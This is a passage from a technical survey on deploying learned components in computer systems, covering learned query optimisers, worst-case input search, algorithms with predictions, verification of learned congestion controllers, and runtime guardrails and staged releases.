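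Much of this happens because an optimiser picks the plan with the lowest predicted time. One slow plan is enough to spoil the choice if its predicted time is far too low. If a model makes this mistake on 1% of plans, independently, a query with 120 possible plans has a 70% chance of including at least one such plan. The median error does not reflect these mistakes, and Heinrich and colleagues found that the learned models' errors were spread more widely in both directions than PostgreSQL's.

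The training data made matters worse because it came from queries that PostgreSQL had already optimised, and a time limit removed many of the slowest runs. The data therefore contained few bad plans, although an optimiser has to recognise bad plans to reject them.

In a further experiment, the researchers supplied the true row counts. PostgreSQL's choices went from 16% slower than the optimum to within 1% of it, while the best learned cost model improved only slightly. For these queries, the old cost formula was nearly good enough, and most of the possible gain would come from better row counts.

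More recent designs have narrowed the gap. *RELOAD* (2026) reports up to 2.4 times fewer slowdowns than Bao, and similar reductions against three other learned optimisers. On TPC-DS, a standard industry benchmark, RELOAD matched but did not beat PostgreSQL's free, traditional optimiser, and the other four learned optimisers did not match it. These figures come from RELOAD's own designers.

*Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025) describes the database industry as hesitant to deploy learned optimisers, with a few exceptions such as Google BigQuery, which uses data from earlier runs to improve later plans. According to *From Code Changes to Slowdowns* (2026), slowdowns on some queries still hold back adoption. This caution is reasonable, because a customer whose nightly report suddenly takes six hours gets no benefit from thousands of other queries running a little faster.

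### Searching for the worst input

A test set contains only the inputs someone happened to collect. Researchers have built programs that search for inputs on which a system performs worse, and have applied several to *traffic engineering*, in which the operator of a large network divides the traffic between each pair of sites over several routes while trying not to overload any link. An optimisation program can compute the best division for known traffic, which gives the search an exact standard for comparison.

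*End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, 2024) presents a search method that needs a precise description of only some of a system's parts. The search found traffic on which a leading learned system did six times worse than the optimum, a much larger gap than the system's designers had found.

*A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (2023) evaluated DOTE, a learned system of this type, on recorded traffic from three production networks. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (2025) compared DOTE with a design that ignores past traffic. The two were about equally good at limiting the load on the busiest link on typical traffic, but DOTE did worse on the traffic least like its training data.

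*Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) introduces LENS, a search method that needs no access to the tested system's internals. LENS starts from a valid table of traffic between sites, changes some entries, and measures how much less traffic the system carries than the optimum. This gap is the reward for a reinforcement learning policy, which gradually learns which changes widen it. LENS then freezes the most damaging entries and continues searching over the rest.

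LENS's main target was LMTE, a traffic-engineering system built around a language model, which had scored above 99.5% on traffic it hadn't seen in training. LENS found traffic for which LMTE fell short of the optimum by 57.5% of the network's total link capacity. Some of that traffic might never occur in practice, so the researchers repeated the search with individual entries and the total capped at their highest values in the training data. The gap was still about 15%. For a learned system that assigns graphics processors to jobs, LENS found an input close to the training data that was more than 25 times as damaging as the worst in the test set.

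LENS also found large gaps in a hand-written traffic rule, so bad worst cases aren't unique to learned components. This kind of search can prove that a bad input exists but can't rule out a worse one, so an auditor can take a small gap after a long search as encouraging evidence but not as a guarantee.

### Algorithms that limit their trust

Theorists working on *algorithms with predictions* look for ways to use a prediction while limiting the damage it can do. They compare an algorithm's performance with that of an ideal one that knows the future, and call the worst possible ratio between the two the competitive ratio. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; a revision of a 2018 paper) uses two versions of this ratio. *Consistency* is the worst ratio when the prediction is perfect, and *robustness* is the worst ratio however wrong the prediction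 is.

Their simplest example is the rent-or-buy problem. Someone needs a machine for an unknown number of days, and can rent it for 1 a day or buy it at any time for 100. If they knew the number of days in advance, they would buy on the first day if it was at least 100 and otherwise rent throughout. The ideal cost is therefore the number of days or 100, whichever is less.

The classical rule, which uses no prediction, rents for 99 days and buys on day 100. In the worst case, the need ends that day, so the total cost is 199 when the lowest possible cost is 100. The ratio is just under 2, and no rule can guarantee a better one without using predictions or randomness.

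Simply trusting a prediction has no such limit. If the model predicts a short need but the need lasts 10,000 days, the customer keeps renting and pays 10,000 instead of 100.

Kumar and colleagues let the prediction move the day of purchase instead. With a purchase price *b* and a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, the customer buys on day λ*b* if the model predicts a long need and on day *b*/λ if it predicts a short one. For *b* = 100 and λ = 0.5, those are days 50 and 200. The worst outcomes are:

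| Prediction | What happens | Cost | Ideal cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | Need lasts 100 days or more | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Long, wrong | Need ends on day 50 | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Short, correct | Need ends before day 100 | Rent only | The same | 1 |
| Short, wrong | Need lasts 200 days or more | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The cost is therefore at most 1.5 times the ideal when the prediction is right and at most 3 times when it is wrong, compared with 2 for the classical rule. In general, the limits are 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ. A smaller λ means more trust in the prediction. At λ = 0.1, the limits are 1.1 and 11. At λ = 1, the prediction has no effect and both limits are 2.

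Choosing λ is a decision about risk, and the mathematics doesn't settle it. As a rough guide, if every case were as bad as the limits allow, a λ of 0.5 would beat the classical rule on average only when more than two-thirds of predictions were right.

The same paper also covers scheduling jobs of unknown length. Always running the job with the shortest predicted time can leave a misjudged job waiting too long, so Kumar and colleagues give that policy only part of the processor's time and share the rest equally among all unfinished jobs. If the prediction-based policy gets 80% of the time, the sum of the jobs' completion times is at most 1.25 times the ideal when the predictions are perfect and at most 10 times when they are useless. Equal sharing alone keeps the sum within 2 times the ideal.

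Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018), in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, apply the idea to caches. They start from the classical Marker algorithm, which marks each requested item and evicts unmarked items at random. Once every item is marked, Marker clears the marks and begins again. The modified version evicts the unmarked item whose next request is predicted to come last, and returns to random choice when a run of bad evictions suggests that the predictions are misleading. The number of misses stays within a constant factor of the minimum if the predictions are perfect, and if they are useless, that factor grows only with the logarithm of the cache's size, much as it does for the original algorithm. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) notes that later papers have tightened these results.

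Such guarantees hold for any predictor and any distribution shift, which no test on recorded data can show. But they apply to simplified problems. In rent-or-buy, the price is known and fixed, and there is only one decision. Real cache items, unlike those in the simplified problem, differ in size and in how long they take to fetch again. The guarantees also limit a ratio rather than the time taken, so a system that stays within a factor of 3 can still miss a deadline. Traditional query optimisers come with no guarantee that a learned one could preserve.

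### Several models at once

The basic guarantees also cover one component at a time, whereas a real host system may combine several. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (Bostandoost, Namyar and colleagues, 2025) examines a program that places virtual machines on servers in a large public cloud. One model predicts whether a virtual machine will use at least 65% of its processor capacity, and another predicts whether it will run for more than two hours. If both are wrong about a demanding, long-running virtual machine, the program may put it on a server that is already strained. When the server overloads, the operator has to move running virtual machines to other servers, which disrupts them and uses network capacity.

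The operator had checked for this risk by replaying recorded requests. Bostandoost and colleagues instead searched for the most harmful combination of requests and errors. To keep the search realistic, they took the models' error rates from production records, including how often both models were wrong together. The search could vary which predictions failed but couldn't make them all fail at once.

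It found cases where the risk of forced moves was up to four times what the replay had shown. Shuffling the requests reduced this only to about 3.5 times, so the mix of virtual machines mattered more than their order. The mix was also plausible, since 46% of the risky feature combinations that the search identified also appeared in three days of production records. When the researchers kept only the harmful virtual machines found in those records and replaced the rest with random ones from the same records, the risk was still about twice what the replay had shown.

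## Proving properties of a learned policy before it is deployed

Even a long search for bad inputs can't rule out a worse one. To do that, an engineer has to prove that a *property* holds for every input the property covers. A property is a precise statement about behaviour, such as "when packet loss is high, the sender never speeds up". To verify a neural network, the engineer chooses a set of inputs and a required output, then either proves that every input in the set gives that output or finds one that doesn't (a counterexample).

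### Carrying ranges through a network

Suppose a controller changes a sender's rate by

0.5 − max(0, 2*x* − *y*),

where *x* is packet loss and *y* is the delay headroom, or how much further the delay could rise before the link's buffer is full. Both run from 0 to 1. The max(0, …) part is a typical artificial neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. An engineer wants to prove that the rate falls whenever loss is at least 0.6 and headroom is at most 0.2.

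A thousand tests would cover a thousand points out of infinitely many. *Interval arithmetic* instead carries the whole range of each input through the calculation:

| Step | Headroom from 0 to 0.2 | Headroom from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2*x* | 1.2 to 2 | 1.2 to 2 |
| 2*x* − *y* | 1 to 2 | 0.2 to 2 |
| max(0, 2*x* − *y*) | 1 to 2 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Rate change | −1.5 to −0.5 | −1.5 to +0.3 |

With little headroom, every possible change is negative, which completes the proof. If headroom can take any value, the range extends to +0.3, and the engineer has to check whether a real input gets there. The input *x* = 0.6, *y* = 1 does, so the wider property is false.

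Interval arithmetic can produce a range that includes outputs no real input produces. Suppose a policy has one input, *x*, and changes the rate by max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* + 0.2). For any *x* from 0.6 to 1, the change is exactly −0.2. Interval arithmetic bounds the first term between 0.6 and 1 and the second between 0.8 and 1.2, then subtracts them as if they were independent, although both depend on the same *x*. The resulting range is −0.6 to +0.2. Because this range includes positive values, the calculation can't prove that the rate never rises for these inputs, even though it never does.

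Cutting the input ranges into smaller pieces helps. The calculated range is −0.4 to 0 both for *x* from 0.6 to 0.8 and for *x* from 0.8 to 1, which proves that the rate never rises for *x* from 0.6 to 1. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each input in a policy with 30 inputs produces 2³⁰ pieces, or about a billion.

Exact solvers avoid the loose bounds of interval arithmetic by splitting each neuron into two cases: either it outputs zero or it outputs its weighted sum. They search for an input that fits some combination of cases and breaks the property. If no such input exists, the property holds. The number of combinations can double with every neuron, so these solvers may take hours on networks that interval arithmetic handles in a moment.

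### Learned congestion control

Most of this work concerns congestion control. A sender doesn't know how much capacity the links on its path have or how many other senders share them. If it sends too fast, packets queue in the buffer at the slowest link, which drops new arrivals once the buffer is full. If it sends too slowly, capacity goes unused. Most senders limit themselves with a *congestion window*, the amount of data they may have in transit without an acknowledgement. Cubic, the Linux default, enlarges the window until packets are lost and then cuts it.

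Aurora, a learned alternative, is a neural network that raises, holds or lowers the sending rate. It has 30 inputs, three statistics for each of its last ten decisions, and a single hidden layer of 48 neurons. Orca is a hybrid. Cubic keeps making the fine adjustments, and at regular intervals a network reads the throughput, loss and delay and outputs a number *a* between −1 and 1. Orca then sets the window to

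2²ᵃ × Cubic's window.

If Cubic's window is 100 packets, Orca can set the window to anything from 25 to 400. The training reward rises with throughput and falls with loss and delay.

Orca's hand-written half, Cubic, is not a safeguard, because the neural network adjusts the window after Cubic sets it. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) ran Orca on links whose capacity they varied. In one run, the delay was low and Cubic raised its window above 100 packets, but the neural network kept cutting it to below 50, leaving most of the link idle. In another, they added random errors of at most 5% to the measured delay, a size that occurs in ordinary measurements. These errors made Orca leave much of the capacity unused.

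### What exact solvers proved and refuted

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, built a tool called whiRL and applied it to Aurora and two other published policies. One, Pensieve, picks the resolution of the next few seconds of a video. The other, DeepRM, assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs. The first version of whiRL could follow a system for only a few steps from its starting point, so it could find violations but seldom prove that there were none. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the tool to runs of any length.

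| Policy and required behaviour | First whiRL | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora never slows down in excellent conditions | Violated | Limit found on the size of the slowdown |
| Aurora eventually speeds up if conditions stay excellent | Unsettled | Proved in seconds |
| Aurora eventually slows down if conditions stay poor | Unsettled | Proved in about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve raises the resolution when downloads are fast | Violated | Not revisited |
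| Pensieve lowers the resolution when downloads are slow | Unsettled | Proved for download times of 4 to 15 seconds |
| DeepRM doesn't wait when everything is free and the jobs are small | Proved | Proved as part of a broader result |
| DeepRM waits when nothing is free | Violated | Proved false in every such case |

Proving that a policy will eventually do something is hard because each decision affects the next inputs. To show that Aurora eventually slows down, whiRL 2.0 searches for five decisions in a row, starting from any state, in which conditions are poor and Aurora doesn't slow down. The solver finds none, so this failure can't last more than four decisions. Two decisions were enough to prove that Aurora eventually speeds up. Each extra decision adds another copy of the network to the problem, which is why the longer proof took hours.

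DeepRM's violations are more serious than Aurora's. Aurora may slow down once on a clear link, but it can't make two decisions in a row without speeding up, so little is lost. Amir and colleagues proved that whenever the queue holds identical jobs, DeepRM ranks starting the second job above waiting, however busy the machines are, so the violations the first tool found were not rare exceptions. The property that DeepRM satisfied held for the same bad reason, since a policy that ranks starting the second job above waiting will also start it when the machines are free. An auditor with only the first set of results would have counted that property as a pass without learning why it held.

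### Verification as part of training

A counterexample shows that a controller is faulty but not how to repair it, and a newly trained controller may fail in the same way. Yang and colleagues therefore put the verifier inside the training loop. They published the final version of their method, C3, as *Canopy* at the EuroSys conference in 2026. The measurements below are from the 2024 version.

One controller was trained to satisfy a performance property and another to satisfy a robustness property. The performance property requires that the window not grow if the queueing delay has stayed in the top quarter of its range over the last few steps, and not shrink if the delay has stayed in the bottom quarter. The robustness property requires that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay change the window by no more than 1%.

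For the performance property, each training step works as follows:

1. The verifier takes the state that the controller has just observed and replaces the delay readings with the whole range that the property covers, cut into five slices. It leaves the other readings as they are.
2. Interval arithmetic gives the range of window changes that the current network could make for each slice.
3. The verifier calculates what share of that range the property permits. If the window could change by anything from −6 to +2 packets and must not grow, the share is 75%.
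4. This share makes up a quarter of the training reward. Orca's original reward makes up the rest.

A simple pass or fail would be a poor reward because a new network would fail almost every time, leaving little to learn from. Yang and colleagues also measured the share while training Orca on its ordinary reward alone. That reward rose during training but the share fell, so Orca had improved its average performance partly by sacrificing the property.

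The controllers were tested on 22 patterns of link capacity, four of them recorded on real networks. The performance-trained controller's 95th-percentile delay was 7–38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29–78% lower on links with large ones. Under 5% measurement noise, Orca's link utilization fell by up to 18%, while the robustness-trained controller's fell by at most 2%.

The method had drawbacks. On links with large buffers and highly variable capacity, the performance-trained controller used 7.5% less of the bandwidth than Orca because it waited for the queue to drain before speeding up. Training ran at about a fifth of the speed. When the researchers raised the verifier's weight from a quarter to three-quarters, delay fell by a further 42%, but the controller used 10% less of the link.

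With one slice instead of five, interval arithmetic produced ranges too wide to guide training well, so the 95th percentile of delay was 1.88 times as high. Ten slices cut the delay by another 27%, but the controller used less bandwidth and training took nearly twice as long.

Yang and colleagues say that C3 produces controllers with "certificates", but they acknowledge that these don't prove the performance property for the controller as a whole. They checked the finished controller at every decision in the tests, this time with 50 slices. Each part of the property held for all 50 slices at between 50% and 71% of decisions, roughly two to six times as often as for Orca. At the other decisions, the controller may break the property, or the calculated ranges may be too wide. Even where the check succeeds, it covers every delay reading in the range but only the throughput and loss observed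 at that moment. The percentage is useful for comparing two controllers, but it isn't enough for an operator who needs the property to hold.

### Bounds on delay in microservices

Many web applications consist of dozens of small programs, or microservices, that call one another. An autoscaler allocates processor cores to each microservice, and an admission controller determines how many requests to accept. Operators typically set a target for tail latency, for example that 99% of requests finish within 100 ms.

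Galileo, which Saxena, Vipat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Performance Robustness for Microservices*, presented at the NSDI conference, estimates how bad the tail latency could get if conditions worsened by a given percentage. It proves nothing about the controller's neural network. It relies on queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to predict what each action would lead to. In its model, a service that can process μ requests a second and receives λ has a 99th-percentile latency of about 4.6/(μ − λ) seconds. Here is how that works out for a single service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800:

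| Both rates worsen by | Capacity | Arrivals | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 800 | 23 ms |
| 5% | 950 | 840 | 42 ms |
| 10% | 900 | 880 | 230 ms |
| 20% | 800 | 960 | No limit, as the queue keeps growing |

A controller that reacts only to the current 23 ms has no reason to add processors, yet a 10% change would take the service well past its target.

Real applications chain many services together, and measuring both rates at each one adds a lot of overhead. Galileo instead fits a curve to the total latencies, changes the allocations slightly, and records how the curve moves. Each round takes 210 seconds. During training, Galileo penalizes actions whose predicted latency exceeds the target, and in use it replaces them with safer ones.

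Its latency bounds are statistical and sometimes fail. The researchers tested them on more than 12,000 recorded situations, after removing periods in which traffic changed drastically. Depending on the type of request, the bounds held in 93–97% of situations for changes of up to 5%, and in 75–93% for changes of up to 20%. A wider safety margin makes a bound more reliable but less informative. For one type of request, a bound computed for 20% changes held in over 90% of situations with changes of up to 10%, but on average it was 9.7 times the worst latency that occurred.

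The bounds were still useful to the autoscaler. Galileo missed the latency target 98–99% less often than the learned autoscaler it extends on a hotel-booking application, and 49–76% less often on a social network. On the hotel-booking application, it used up to 22% more processor cores. The admission controller's results are less convincing. It missed the target 0–6% less often on the hotel-booking application and 1–60% less often on the social network, but it let through 40% and 35% fewer requests on average, respectively.

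### Proofs about hand-written schedulers

The properties so far are fragments. For a fuller list of what a policy should do, the best place to look is the work on hand-written schedulers. Fatima, Minhas and Rashid (2026), in *A Comparative Formal Verification Framework for General-Purpose CPU Scheduling in Rocq*, published proofs about six classic scheduling rules. Rocq is a program in which people write proofs and a computer checks every step. These are the main properties they considered:

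- The scheduler picks the task that its rule prescribes.
- No task disappears or turns into two.
- The same situation always leads to the same choice.
- The processor does some work whenever a task is ready.
- Every task eventually runs.
- Each task gets its fair share of the processor.

The proofs that Rocq has accepted hold for a waiting list of any length. One theorem, for example, is that running the first-in-first-out scheduler once for each waiting task empties the list. Such proofs are manageable because the rules are short. Four of the six rules run the task with the smallest value of some number, such as its arrival time or the processor time it has already used, so much of the argument for one can be reused for the others. A trained network has no comparable structure on which to base a proof.

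Even so, the list is far from finished. Fatima and colleagues proved only for two rules, first-in-first-out and shortest-job-first, that every task eventually runs, and only if all the tasks are there at the start. Shortest-job-first needs this condition because newly arriving short tasks could otherwise starve a long one. Fairness is still unproven for four of the rules. For lottery scheduling, which draws tickets to choose the next task, they proved that each task wins exactly the draws its tickets cover, but not that its share of wins evens out over many draws. The models also leave out interrupts, memory management and multiple processor cores.

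Other projects have proved different parts. The seL4 project verified the code of a complete small kernel, including its scheduler, and Prosa provides proofs that sets of tasks will meet their deadlines under given scheduling rules. No single project has supplied a complete proof for an ordinary scheduler, so it would be unfair to expect one for a learned scheduler. It is still reasonable to ask which items on the list someone has proved, and under what conditions.

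The shortest-job-first proofs are also directly relevant to learned components. The rule uses an estimate of each task's length, and the proofs would hold even if a neural network supplied that estimate and got it badly wrong. A bad estimate could make the schedule slow, but it couldn't make a task disappear or leave the processor idle. Where a learned component only feeds a prediction into a hand-written rule, as in Google's Borg, a proof about the rule may therefore be more useful than one about the network, and it would still hold if the model changed.

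### Objections and replies

It is easy to write a property that a useless policy satisfies. A controller that never changes its window satisfies both parts of C3's performance property, because the window neither grows when delay is high nor shrinks when delay is low. It also satisfies the robustness property. C3 avoids learning such a policy only because most of its reward still comes from throughput and delay. The requirement that Aurora eventually speed up on a clear link would rule out this controller, so a set of properties can be much stronger than any one of them.

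A property can also be wrong. In the example at the start of this section, the counterexample was a controller that speeds up despite heavy loss when the buffer is empty. But on a wireless link, the loss might come from a weak signal rather than congestion, and speeding up could then be right. Amir and colleagues argue that network policies are easier to specify than image classifiers because their inputs are quantities such as delay and loss instead of pixels. An engineer can usually say what should happen when both are high. Properties also differ in how much they cover. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) say that earlier verification in this field has mostly dealt with "point properties", and they propose more general, symbolic ones.

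Proofs about long-run performance need a model of the network as well as of the policy. According to Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, that model would have to include how each decision changes the number of packets in transit, how those packets fill the queue, how the queue causes loss and delay, how these affect the next decision, and what other traffic is doing at the same time. They consider this prohibitively difficult for a system as complex as Sage, a leading learned congestion controller. The proofs about Aurora avoid the difficulty by assuming that conditions stay excellent or stay poor, and C3 avoids it by checking one decision at a time. Neither approach can show that a controller will achieve reasonable throughput over a whole minute.

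Hè and colleagues' tool, ReGuard, instead searches for network conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several hand-written rules would have done. This comparison excludes cases where the network is so bad that no controller could do well. In one of the scenarios they show, the learned controller Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, a hand-written rule. Across three learned controllers, ReGuard found performance 43–64% below what was achievable. For now, it is sensible to prove what can be proved about single decisions and to search for bad cases over longer periods.

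Size also limits the method. Amir and colleagues wrote in 2021 that networks with millions of parameters were out of reach, and sequences of decisions make the problem harder. One counterargument is that a component that has to respond in microseconds must be small anyway. Aurora has 48 hidden neurons, and Orca's network has two layers of 256. *NN4SysBench*, a set of verification problems from computer systems, includes learned congestion control over several steps. The annual competition for neural-network verifiers used an earlier version of it for three consecutive years, which provides a regular measure of what the solvers can handle. The counterargument doesn't apply to newer controllers built around language models, such as the traffic-engineering system LMTE. It also covers only one network at a time, and the LDOS team's SIGOPS post describes scaling verification to combinations of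 learned models and hand-written code as future work.

Retraining is the hardest problem in practice, because a proof about a network applies only to the exact weights the solver examined. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until each earned about the same average reward. They then looked for poor network conditions in which each copy failed to slow down. In some copies the failures depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent congestion readings, and in others on the size of the readings. A proof about one copy therefore can't be relied on for another, even if their test scores match.

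Retraining a controller to remove a known fault can create new ones. When Hè and colleagues fine-tuned Sage on difficult scenarios, including the one where it had done badly, its throughput in that scenario improved but stayed below what was achievable. It also got worse on a benchmark where it had previously done well. The engineer therefore has to recheck every property after any retraining, not only the one that failed.

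Much of that work can be automated. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a method that analyses the controlled system once and reuses the resulting formulas to check every new network. For a car with adaptive cruise control, checking a network took between 47 and 300 seconds. When the check found counterexamples in one network, the researchers trained it further, starting some of the runs from those situations, and checked it again with the same formulas. A team that releases a new model every month could easily include a check of that length.

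Such a schedule suits a component like the inlining policy in LLVM, which stays frozen between releases, but not YouTube's cache, where the network keeps learning from viewers' requests while it runs. By the time a 4.5-hour proof finished, the server would have long since replaced the weights being verified. For a component like the cache, the operator can prove properties of the surrounding code in advance, but has to monitor the policy's own behaviour while it runs.

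## Monitoring in operation and falling back

A component that stays frozen between releases also needs monitoring, even if engineers have proved properties of it. A proof covers the network's weights and a description of the system around them, and the real system may not match that description. Suppose a solver has proved that a sender slows down whenever its delay reading is above 5,000 microseconds, and a driver update then starts reporting the delay in milliseconds. A delay of 20,000 microseconds now reaches the sender's policy as 20, and the policy speeds up even though the proof is still valid, because the proved property applies only to readings in microseconds.

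*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) lists misconfigured drivers and changes in the meaning of data among the faults to expect on a cloud platform with millions of servers. In their paper on learned policies in operating systems, Saxena and colleagues argue that methods that build verification into training often need a model of the host system. Such a model is hard to write for an operating system and is always approximate, so someone still has to check the property verified in training on the running machine.

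### Trigger, rule and action

The researchers propose the *guardrail*, a runtime monitor that checks a property and takes a fixed corrective action when the property fails. A kernel developer writes its three parts. The trigger determines when to check, either at regular intervals or whenever the kernel calls a particular function. The rule is the condition that should hold, such as a latency of at most 20 ms, and the action is what the kernel does if it doesn't. A compiler would then turn the guardrail into a small program that runs inside the kernel, although the researchers' slides still list this step as an open problem.

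Keeping the trigger separate from the rule lets the developer control the overhead. A check that takes one microsecond would use 10% of a processor core if it ran on each of 100,000 decisions a second, and almost nothing if it ran once a second.

Saxena and colleagues describe six kinds of property:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | The range and quartiles of recent inputs match those seen in training |
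| Similar inputs give similar outputs | Slight noise in the measured delay doesn't swing a sender's rate |
| Outputs are legal | A memory policy never allocates more than is available |
| Decisions are good enough | A cache policy gets more hits than random eviction would |
| The model is worth its overhead | Running it takes less time than it saves |
| Fairness and liveness | No ready task waits more than 100 ms |

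A check on inputs can give a warning before anything slows down, but it is only a rough guide to harm. As the storage server example showed, a tiny measured shift can still do great damage. Checks on decision quality and fairness measure harm directly, and would be just as useful for a hand-written policy.

The system can respond to a violation in four ways. *Report* logs the violation and the inputs behind it, which suits early warnings. *Replace* swaps the learned policy for the fallback. *Retrain* fits the model to newer data, but it runs offline, so it doesn't help requests already waiting. *Deprioritise* lowers the priority of some tasks or kills them to free resources, as Linux already does when memory runs out. Saxena and colleagues would reserve this action for cases where no fallback is feasible.

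### Switching LinnOS off

The worked example is LinnOS, a learned component for storage clusters that keep copies of the same data on several solid-state drives. Its model uses how long recent requests took and how many requests are pending to predict whether a new request will be fast or slow. If the prediction is "slow", the kernel withdraws the request and the cluster sends it to another copy. A *false submit* is a request that the model predicted would be fast but was slow.

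Every second, a timer triggers the guardrail to check whether the false-submit rate is at most 0.05. If the rate is higher, the guardrail sets a switch called ml_enabled to false. Saxena and colleagues show in their slides that LinnOS needs only two small changes. It has to save its false-submit rate where the guardrail can read it, and check the switch before using a prediction. For example, if the model predicts that 10,000 requests in one second will be fast and 700 of them are slow, the rate is 7%, so at the next check the guardrail turns the model off and the kernel returns to its default behaviour.

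Saxena and colleagues plot the moving average of request latency over time. The guardrail fires about midway, and afterwards the average is lower than for LinnOS without a guardrail. They don't quantify the improvement, and a moving average gives little information about tail latency. This one demonstration, with one model and one property, shows that the switch can help, but not how often such a guardrail would fire too late or unnecessarily.

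I would expect trouble with the threshold in particular.

The rule compares the model's false-submit rate with a fixed 5%, not with the fallback's rate. If 10% of requests to the drive are temporarily slow, a default that sends every request there does worse than a model with 6% false submits, yet the guardrail would still turn the model off.

The published rule doesn't turn the model back on. It couldn't do so by waiting for the false-submit rate to drop below 5%, because a model that is off makes no false submits. The rate would fall to zero, the kernel would turn the model back on, and the guardrail would soon fire again. To know when the model has recovered, the kernel would have to keep running it without acting on its predictions, and compare them with what happened. Engineers call this a *shadow run*.

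### Checks that belong to one agent

SOL, which Wang and colleagues developed at Microsoft three years before the guardrails paper, takes a different approach. It is a framework for the small management programs, called agents (unrelated to language models), that run on each server in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure had 77 of these agents, none of which learned on the server itself, and the researchers judged that 35% could benefit from doing so.

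An agent's developer must supply *callbacks*, functions that SOL calls at set times. One checks each incoming reading, and another checks the model's accuracy. A third can supply a cautious default prediction when accuracy is poor. Others measure the agent's effect on the server, limit the damage if that effect is bad, and restore the server to a clean state. SOL runs the model separately from the code that acts on its predictions, and gives each prediction an expiry time, so a stalled model can't hold up a decision.

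Wang and colleagues tested this by breaking things on purpose. One of their agents learns when to run a processor faster than its normal speed, which can improve performance but uses more power:

| Injected failure | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings are impossible values | Performance falls by 17% | No loss |
| Model always picks the top speed, for work limited by the disk | Power rises by 268% | Power rises by 18% |
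| Predictions stall for 30 seconds just as the work ends | Power rises by 36% | Power rises by 3% |

These results are much stronger evidence than the LinnOS trace. Still, the researchers themselves chose the failures, had designed a safeguard for each, and ran the experiments on a single server.

Saxena and colleagues object that SOL ties each check to a single agent. Suppose one agent manages a server's cores, another its clock speed and a third its memory, and each may add up to 10% to a customer's response time. All three can pass their checks while the customer's requests take 33% longer (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). A guardrail on the total response time would catch this, but it wouldn't show which agent to turn off.

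They also say that SOL leaves too much work to developers, but the evidence is mixed. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt an existing agent in SOL, the code grew only from 1,900 lines to 1,990, including safeguards that the original lacked. Choosing sensible thresholds may well take longer than writing the extra code. SOL's clean-up callback is a practical advantage because it lets an operations engineer stop a misbehaving agent without knowing how it works.

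### Trying a policy out before everyone depends on it

Large operators also try to catch a bad policy before it reaches all their users. A shadow run, which records a model's outputs without acting on them, works well for forecasts, such as how long a virtual machine will last, because operators see the outcome whether or not they use the forecast. It is less informative about decisions that change what happens next. If a congestion controller's slowdown is never applied, operators don't learn whether it would have emptied the queue.

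In a *staged release*, the operator turns the policy on for a small share of machines or customers and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 machines has less than a 10% chance of including an affected machine. The stages must cover data files as well as code, as Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 showed.

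*PerfGuard* (Ammerlaan, Antonius and colleagues, 2021) reports slowdowns in SCOPE, an internal Microsoft system that runs hundreds of thousands of data-processing jobs a day. The slowdowns came from learned row counts, cost models and choices of parallelism, and from query steering. Before each release of the optimiser, engineers re-ran tens of thousands of jobs on test machines and investigated hundreds of slowdowns by hand, but the sample still didn't represent the whole workload. Releasing a feature to one tier of customers at a time was also difficult, because key customers had to agree and wanted to know which slowdowns to expect, which is hard to predict for a learned model. The PerfGuard system therefore uses the changes in a job's plan to predict whether the job will slow down, so that engineers can spend their test runs on the uncertain cases. About 20% of its selections were wrong.

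QO-Advisor, the subject of *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft*, goes further and automates the whole process. SCOPE's optimiser has 256 rules for transforming queries. Once a day, QO-Advisor looks for recurring jobs that would run better with one rule switched on or off:

1. It finds the rules that could affect a job's plan, about ten on average.
2. A model suggests switching one of them.
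3. The optimiser recompiles the job, and QO-Advisor drops the suggestion if the estimated cost is higher.
4. A test cluster runs one job of that type with and without the change.
5. A second model predicts the saving in processing time from the change in the amount of data read and written. The suggestion passes only if the predicted saving is at least 10%.
6. The optimiser applies the change the next time a job of that type arrives.

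Changing one rule at a time gives up some possible gains, but engineers can see which change caused a slowdown and undo it. *Towards Building Autonomous Data Services on Azure* (2024) gives the same reason for steering in small steps.

The second model is needed because running times are so noisy. When the team ran the same jobs ten times without changing anything, latency varied by over 5% for more than 90% of the jobs, and by over 100% for a few. A single test can therefore make a useless change look good. *From Code Changes to Slowdowns* notes that slowdowns of 10% or less can be detected in the cloud if both versions run on the same machines in random order. That takes repeated runs, and SCOPE's test budget was too small for them.

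On 70 jobs in a test environment, QO-Advisor cut total processing time by 14.3% and total latency by 8.9%. But latency rose for 20% of the jobs, by about 45% in the worst case. Without the second model, more than 40% of the jobs got slower. The team warns that slowdowns in even 1% of jobs could overwhelm its support staff. Only about 5% of jobs typically receive a suggestion, so slowdowns in 20% of those would reach that 1%, although some of the apparent slowdowns are probably noise. The paper doesn't report how often Microsoft later withdrew changes.

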